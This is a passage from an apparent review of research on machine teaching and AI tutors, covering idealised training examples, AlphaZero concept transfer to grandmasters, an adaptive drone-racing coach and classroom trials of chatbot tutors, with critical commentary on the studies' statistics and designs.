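The best lesson for the low-capacity learner has ten short lines, all close to 0.13 in length, and ten long ones, all close to 0.87. Psychologists call a training set like this idealised, because it leaves out the ambiguous cases. Machine learning researchers usually aim instead for a training set that resembles the test.

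The formula shows why idealised examples help. Suppose the test line has a length of 0.75. After the lesson above, the low-capacity learner calls it long 95% of the time. If the two clumps were instead close to the boundary, at 0.435 and 0.565, the figure would drop to 71%, because the memories of short and long lines would be almost equally similar to the test line. Clumps at the two extremes would give 90%, because they would be too far from most test lines. The high-capacity learner is right more than 99.9% of the time after any of these lessons.

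Patil and colleagues compared four training sets. "Spread" has lines spaced outwards from the boundary, and "random" has lines of random length with labels drawn from the overlapping categories. The models' expected accuracy on the test was:

| Training set | Low-capacity learner | High-capacity learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Spread | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 60.3% | 78.4% |
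| Random | 66.8% | 73.8% |

They then taught 600 people, each with one of the four sets. During the lesson, people were 89.9% accurate with the far clumps and 65.2% accurate with random lines, but the far clumps are also much easier to classify. On the common test, people did significantly better after the far clumps or the spread lines than after the other two sets. They did worst after the near clumps, although 97% of them could tell the two nearest training lines apart. The low-capacity model predicted this result, but the high-capacity model predicted that near clumps would be better than random lines.

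In reviews published by the NIPS conference, which accepted the paper, one reviewer called a random teacher "a pretty low bar". Another argued that beating a single random set can't show that idealisation is the best strategy for people. This reviewer also pointed out that the researchers had built in some of the idealisation by giving every training line the more likely label for its length. Patil and colleagues replied that they were comparing lessons for two versions of one learner, and that the optimiser itself had moved the lines away from the boundary.

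That answers the complaint about what the model recommends, but not the complaint about people. People learned no better from the far clumps than from the spread lines (p = 0.42), which were among the best lessons for the high-capacity learner. The experiment is therefore good evidence for avoiding examples near the boundary, but it doesn't show that the computed positions are best.

### Clearer pictures of moths and moles

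In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) taught people to classify photographs of moths, skin lesions and colon tissue. These are more complex than lines, which differ in only one respect and have a boundary the teacher knows exactly. As a stand-in for human vision, the researchers used an image-recognition network trained to resist small, misleading changes to a picture. The network's score for the correct category was a better predictor than earlier measures of which pictures people would get wrong.

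Talbot and colleagues used this score to select easier training pictures. They also altered pictures to raise the score, which in one case enlarged the distinctive spots on a moth's wings. Both changes faded out as the lesson went on. Everyone then took a test on random, unaltered pictures. With four categories to choose from, guessing would score 25%:

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
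|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Selected, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| The same selection, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| The same enhancement, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Selected and enhanced, from easy to hard | 60% | 47% |

The combined method clearly outperformed random pictures and shortened the lesson by 20% or more. However, learners were not significantly more accurate with it than with fading enhancement alone or the shuffled selection of easier pictures. Selected pictures worked at least as well in random order, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing easier pictures rather than from progressing to harder ones. An easy-to-hard order did not help in Lee and colleagues' robot demonstrations either. But enhanced pictures did work better when the enhancement faded.

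These results extend Patil and colleagues' finding to more realistic categories. But strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma obvious while hiding how varied harmless moles are. The skin pictures also came mostly from pale-skinned patients, so a network trained on them might exaggerate features that are less typical of melanoma on darker skin.

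### Teachers who arrange the material differently

A teacher who knows every answer can still choose unhelpful examples if the teacher and student see different items as similar. Haug and colleagues studied learners that lack some of the teacher's features. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, studied teachers and students who have the same items but arrange them differently. The published version, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2025), calls the experimental setting GRADE.

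To measure representational alignment, the researchers list the distance between every pair of items in the teacher's arrangement, do the same for the student's, and correlate the two lists. Identical arrangements score 1, and so do mirror images, because mirroring doesn't change the distances.

A row of six cells shows how alignment affects a lesson. The three on the left are red and the three on the right are blue. The teacher may reveal one cell of each colour, and the student gives every other cell the colour of the nearest revealed one. A perfectly aligned teacher reveals the middle cell of each group, cells 2 and 5, and the student colours the rest correctly.

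Suppose the teacher mistakenly swaps cells 2 and 3, and also cells 5 and 6, which gives an alignment of 0.66. This teacher reveals cells 3 and 6, believing them to be the middle ones. Cell 4 is next to cell 3, so the student wrongly calls it red and gets three of the four remaining cells right, or 75%. An aligned teacher who gives the wrong colour 10% of the time would produce an average accuracy of 90%. In this example, the aligned teacher is better unless it gives the wrong colour more than 25% of the time.

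Sucholutsky and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on larger grids, where the categories were either columns or quadrants. They varied the teacher's alignment by swapping cells and its expertise by giving it wrong labels. In these simulations, students often learned more from an aligned teacher with some errors than from a misaligned expert. At a given error rate, more alignment helped unless the teacher made too many errors.

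The simulated teachers then chose examples for 480 people. Some people saw a blank grid of 36 cells, and others a grid of 49 stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by body shape. The teacher revealed one label per category, and people labelled the rest. On average, raising alignment by 0.1 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on the blank grid (p = 0.054) and by 1.4 points with the dinosaurs (p = 0.037).

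Sucholutsky and colleagues also report that people did about as well with a teacher who had an alignment of 0.8 and an error rate of 40% as with a faultless teacher whose alignment was 0.3. But no one in the study had a teacher who made errors; the researchers simulated them afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and marking people's responses again. This can't show how people would react to a wrong label, which they might notice or might apply to half the grid. The comparison also seems to overstate the value of alignment, since by the averages above, raising alignment from 0.3 to 0.8 adds only 7 to 10 points. The study therefore provides moderate evidence that alignment helps people, but its estimate of how much expertise alignment can replace comes only from a calculation.

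The simulated student also matched some people poorly. When the categories were columns, several participants filled in the grid with repeating patterns instead of copying the nearest label. "Alignment" here meant agreement with the grid on the screen. The researchers assumed that people judged similarity by position on the grid, and did not measure how similar the dinosaurs looked to each person.

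### Large and varied classes

A teacher with many students has to choose one set of examples for all of them. Sucholutsky and colleagues examined this only in simulations. In one, 1,000 students with varied arrangements had access to 30 teachers:

| How students get a teacher | Average accuracy | Students scoring at least 45% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32% | 8% |
| Everyone gets the most accurate teacher | 38% | 18% |
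| Matched by alignment and error rate | 39% | 23% |
| Best possible matching | 49% | 53% |

Matching students to teachers barely improved on giving every student the expert teacher, and the differences were about as large as the standard errors. The best possible matching did much better than the expert, which suggests that alignment matters a great deal but that a single correlation is too crude to predict which teacher will suit which student.

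Another simulation had ten groups of similar students but well-aligned teachers for only five. The researchers added a teacher who predicted how each student would respond and chose the examples with the best average result. This raised the accuracy of some poorly served students by up to 10 points, but the benefit shrank as the class grew, because one set of examples had to suit more arrangements. A teacher who made errors could help fewer students before results got worse. Melo and Lopes's fork had the same basic problem, since no single demonstration suited both robots.

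### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

Each of these teachers started with a known set of categories to teach. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess players ideas from AlphaZero that nobody had yet identified. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and its search explores how the game might continue.

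Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that explain why AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another. They represented each idea as a concept vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal activity. Let z⁺ be the activity at step t of the continuation AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ the activity at the same step of one it rejected. They looked for

the v with the smallest total absolute weight, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

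The concept is therefore something more strongly present throughout the chosen line. If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the weights small forces most of them to zero, which makes the concept simpler. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition as written, like the all-zero reward in IRL, so a usable version also needs a minimum margin.

To find sophisticated ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. This produced many vectors, but some described familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered the vectors in two ways.

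The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student:

1. Find positions where the concept distinguishes AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one.
2. Pick the most recent earlier version that agrees with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of them.
3. Train this student to match the final AlphaZero's move probabilities in some of the positions.
4. Test how often the two agree in the rest, and compare the result with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

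This removed 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty filter then kept only the vectors that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity in AlphaZero's games than in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. The players first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

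| Player (anonymised) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept beforehand, and two of four afterwards.

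Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If eight whole-number scores rose, two fell and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain may still be larger than chance would explain, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests, especially as the 13 concepts came from only four people.

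The grandmasters also had no control group. Patil and colleagues compared their lessons with random examples, as did Talbot and colleagues, and even AlphaZero's earlier version was compared with one trained on random positions. The grandmasters might have improved as much after studying any of AlphaZero's games, by learning to consider moves that look unnatural. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that such experienced players already look for unusual moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since random allocation does little to balance the difficulty of sets of four.

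The scores could also understate what the players learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

### What the machine filter leaves untested

The grandmasters in the study saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter, which used a simulated student. The study has no results for concepts that failed, so we can't tell whether people would have found those harder to learn. In the earlier version of the paper, Schut and colleagues wrote that teaching another AI "may be inherently different from teaching humans".

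People may well learn differently from the simulated student, which was an earlier version of the teacher with the same architecture and a shared training history. Experiments on subliminal learning found that a model can pick up traits from a closely related model through data that have little effect on other models. An earlier AlphaZero might likewise learn from patterns in its successor's choices that no person could use. The filter could also reject lessons that a grandmaster could learn, because the student only had moves to copy, while a grandmaster can ask what a move is for.

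Patil and colleagues fitted their simulated student to human answers, and Talbot and colleagues checked theirs against human errors. Researchers could check AlphaZero's earlier version in the same way by giving players puzzles from both accepted and rejected concepts without saying which were which. They could recruit hundreds of club players, because a test of the filter could use ideas that are new only to players at that level. Schut and colleagues needed the world's best players because they wanted ideas new to everyone.

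## AI coaches and tutors: help now or skill later

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had to find every move themselves. An AI teacher that works alongside a learner can do part of the task, so the learner may perform well during a lesson without getting any better. Wang and colleagues designed their drone-racing coach to avoid this. Their pilots steer a simulated drone through gates, using the view from its onboard camera. Pilots may come to depend on the coach if it corrects every mistake, but if it stops helping too early, they may crash repeatedly and learn little.

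### Why the coach has its own reward

If the coach shared the learner's reward for a fast lap, as in an assistance game, and was the better pilot, it should simply fly the drone itself. Wang and colleagues therefore define a coaching game in which only the learner's reward depends on the flight as it happens, including any help. The coach's reward is the value of independence:

r_coach(s, θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the coach gives no more help ]

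Here s is the drone's current situation, θ is the learner's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the task rewards the learner would earn by flying alone from now on. The coach receives little reward for guiding a novice round the track at record speed unless the novice could then fly better alone.

The conflict arises because the learner wants to do well today. A learner who cared only about racing without help next month would have much the same goal as the coach, and an assistance game that counted next month's race would also reward teaching.

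Having two rewards also makes the game harder to solve, because the coordinator that simplifies an assistance game works only with a single shared reward. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing a model of how learners act and improve and treating the learner as part of the environment, so the coach can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar approach in Minecraft, and both results depend on the fixed model of the person.

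### The simulated pilot

The coach helps by mixing an expert program's steering with the learner's:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

At λ = 0 the learner has full control, and at λ = 1 the expert does. If the expert would turn right at 60% of the maximum rate while the learner turns left at 20%, then with λ at 0.5 the drone turns right at 20%. The coach sets separate λ values for turning and for tilting sideways, and keeps adjusting both values based on the drone's motion and the learner's estimated skill.

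Wang and colleagues make the Boltzmann rule easier to compute by drawing each simulated learner's command from a bell curve centred on the best command. The curve is wide for novices and narrow for experts.

The learner's skill then changes at random. A success may raise it a level, leave it unchanged or lower it, while a failure may raise it or leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues assume that novices learn most from success and that skilled pilots learn more from failure than novices do. They vary the exact rates between training episodes so that the coach can handle different learners.

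These assumptions largely determine when the coach should help. If p is the chance of success, and we ignore the chance of dropping back, then

chance of improving = p × (chance after a success) + (1 − p) × (chance after a failure)

Suppose help raises a novice's chance of success from 20% to 90%, and a skilled pilot's from 60% to 90%. With some invented learning rates, the chances of improving are:

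| Learner | After a success | After a failure | Overall, with help | Overall, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 5% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Skilled | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 11% |

The coach should help the novice and leave the skilled pilot alone. If we swapped the two learners' rates, it should do the opposite.

### What the training leaves out

Calculating the value of independence would mean repeatedly simulating what would happen if the coach left, so during training Wang and colleagues instead reward the coach for each rise in skill. They prove that if, at every skill level, one coach makes improvement at least as likely as another does, its value of independence is also at least as high, averaged over starting positions. The proof assumes that skill never falls, but skill can fall in the training simulation.

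The coach's planning horizon is also very short for a system meant to build lasting skill. It makes 50 decisions a second and discounts each step by 1%, so an improvement five seconds away counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one. Each training episode ends once the learner's skill changes. The coach therefore learns to produce the next improvement quickly rather than to plan a whole course.

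A more basic problem is that the simulated pilot used in training never relies on the coach, even though such reliance motivated the coaching game. Its commands depend on its skill and the drone's situation, but not on how much help it is getting. A real pilot who notices that the coach will correct every turn may stop trying to steer well. The model allows skill to drop after a success, which could crudely represent this, but the drop doesn't depend on how much of the steering the coach did.

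The simulated pilot's mistakes are also random, since its commands vary around the best one. Real novices may have consistent bad habits, such as turning too late at every gate. Training on random errors doesn't teach a coach to detect and correct such habits.

### Forty minutes with 33 pilots

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people, almost all with little or no experience flying drones, to one of three coaches. The first was the trained coach. The second reduced its help on a fixed schedule, regardless of the pilot's skill. The third was a copilot that changed the pilot's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same kinds of spoken advice and visual cues. The computer handled thrust and forward tilt, so the pilots only had to steer.

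Everyone flew two laps alone, then 15 training laps over about 40 minutes, then two more laps alone. The trained coach couldn't see a pilot's skill directly, so it estimated skill separately for each gate from how quickly the pilot passed through. Every three coached laps, the pilot flew one alone to give a clearer measurement. The improvements between the tests before and after training were:

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
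|---|---|---|
| Trained coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Copilot | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

These p-values compare each group with its own earlier performance. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups with one another, the trained coach's group did better on both measures, but the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16. With 11 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it doesn't establish one. A significant improvement in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

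No group practised without a coach, so some of the 27.9% may be what anyone would gain from 15 laps of practice. The final test rightly measured whether people could fly alone, but it came straight after training and used the same track, so it didn't measure whether they kept the skill or could use it elsewhere.

The study also didn't compare coaches trained on different models of skill change, so it can't show whether the assumed model is correct. The trained coach gave novices more help and concentrated its help around the gates, but a simple hand-written rule might do both. The fixed schedule did neither, so the results are better evidence for adapting help to the pilot and the situation than for any particular account of how people learn from failure.

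Evidence on other physical skills is similarly thin. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Trainees with AI tutors scored slightly higher on technical skill than those with expert instructors, by 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), but the review rates the certainty of this result as low.

### When practice improves and learning does not

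Classroom trials are much larger, and they show what can happen when learners do respond to the help they get. In a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two versions of GPT-4 with ordinary maths practice. "GPT Base" resembled the standard ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had prompts designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school and covered four 90-minute sessions. Students practised with or without AI, then took an exam without it:

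| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base tried to use it as a crutch during practice. In terms of the coaching game, both chatbots greatly increased the learner's reward but not the coach's. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly cautions that the tutor's safeguards prevented a loss but did not produce a gain.

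According to Edutopia, the researchers gave GPT Tutor advice from teachers on common mistakes and told it to offer hints instead of answers. It therefore had general information about what students get wrong, but no running estimate of what each student knew. The two versions differed in several ways, so the trial can't show whether the advice or the withheld answers made the difference.

Signs of the same problem also appear outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that AI had reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study compared problems by how easily AI could solve them, and students by how much supervision they had. This makes it weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it covers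 a much longer period.

### The same kind of chatbot with a better result

An unguarded chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions banned AI, while the rest allowed it and provided an ordinary ChatGPT account, with no tutoring prompts or model of the student.

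Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations (SD), on a test without it immediately afterwards. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD (p = 0.068). The immediate result may be slightly inflated, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules cut the immediate effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

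Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs and divided the users by whether ChatGPT worked with them, did the work for them, or both. The differences from students without AI, in SD, were:

| Role of ChatGPT | Essay written with AI available | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
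| Did the work | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The students whose essays improved most with AI had no advantage a week later. But this group was only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people. They also chose how to use ChatGPT, so they might have learned less than the others anyway.

Randomised comparisons give firmer evidence that the way people use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards more active use of the same AI tool, for instance by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four, the steered learners scored higher on later tests. One of these was the Turkish trial, where students who had used the tutoring version scored 0.18 SD higher than those who had used the unguarded version. In the other two experiments, steering made no clear difference to learning.

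The studies also differed in what students could gain by taking shortcuts. The undergraduates all had the same limited time, and most used all of it, so AI didn't shorten their studying. They also knew that they would be tested and that each correct answer would earn them a lottery ticket. These conditions brought the learner's reward closer to the coach's, which may help explain why the same kind of chatbot was less harmful.

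### Tutors built around a course

An AI tutor can also keep students working by following a planned lesson. *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports a test of one by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Half the students had a lesson with the tutor at home while the others had an active-learning class, and the groups swapped the following week. Students scored an average of 4.4 on the test after the tutor's lesson and 3.6 after the class, and they improved about twice as much over their earlier test with the tutor.

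The instructors wrote detailed prompts for each lesson, so the tutor followed their plan instead of building its own model of each student. Students with the tutor also worked at their own pace and got individual feedback, either of which could explain the improvement. The tests measured learning from single lessons, not how much students would remember by the end of the course.

Three larger or more varied trials from 2026 also found benefits:

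- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes with and without AI tools that instructors had designed. Results on exams that students couldn't use AI for, mostly on paper and under supervision, rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) relative to the control classes.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to the platform scored 2.56 marks higher, or 0.33 SD. However, 31% of pupils missed the final test, and more of them were in the control group.
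- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The AI tutors had only two prompts, one for planning lessons and problems and one for live tutoring, and based their study plans on a test taken beforehand.

Unlike the Turkish trial, these studies suggest that AI can improve learning as well as performance during practice. But none isolates the value of modelling the learner, because the comparison groups didn't have the AI tool. Any benefit could have come from clearer explanations, extra practice or faster feedback.

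### Adding a model of the student

Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, came much closer to isolating it. They taught a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lectures and chatbot, which gave hints but was told not to give answers until students had made a serious effort. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem using a model of the student.

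In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, most language models teach as if they had inferred what the learner is missing, but the learner's path is short and free of slips. Programming homework is much messier. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard method in educational software, uses right and wrong answers to infer whether a student has mastered a skill. In the programming course Chung and colleagues studied, students rarely succeeded the first time and kept trying until they did, so right and wrong answers were little help in judging mastery. The researchers counted attempts instead, using a language model to filter out those that changed only details such as spacing.

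The program describes each student by a starting level, a learning speed and the best performance they could reach. It assigns a probability to each of many possible combinations and updates these probabilities after every problem. Suppose a strong student needs one serious attempt on average, a struggling student needs three, and the program starts by giving the two types equal probability. It models the number of serious attempts with a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts. After three attempts, the probability that the student is struggling would be 79%. If two of those attempts had only changed the spacing, only one would count as serious, and the probability would be 29%.

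The program then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that leads to the best predicted performance, and gives the student the first problem in that sequence. This is close to what the ideal teacher in rational-teaching theory would do.

Students given the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than those given the fixed order on a final written exam without digital devices (770 students analysed, p < 0.05). The benefit was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Students given the adaptive order completed about as many problems as those given the fixed order, but they spent more time on them and asked the chatbot more productive questions. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains the gain, though they acknowledge that something else could have caused both.

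The gain is smaller than in several other trials, but it came from adding the adaptive order to an AI tutor that students already had. Every group had AI, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot itself helped or harmed students.

As with the drone coach, the researchers designed the model of learning by hand. They assumed that students learn more from harder problems, and adjusted the details using data from a pilot study. The relevant pilot analysis included only 28 students, but it suggested that harder problems helped those with some Python experience and not beginners. In the main trial, beginners were the ones who benefited. The program may therefore have worked even though its model was wrong about them, perhaps because frequent evidence from their attempts kept the problems at a difficulty they could manage. Comparing the program with a simple rule, such as setting a harder problem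 after a quick success and an easier one after a struggle, would show whether the detailed model was necessary.
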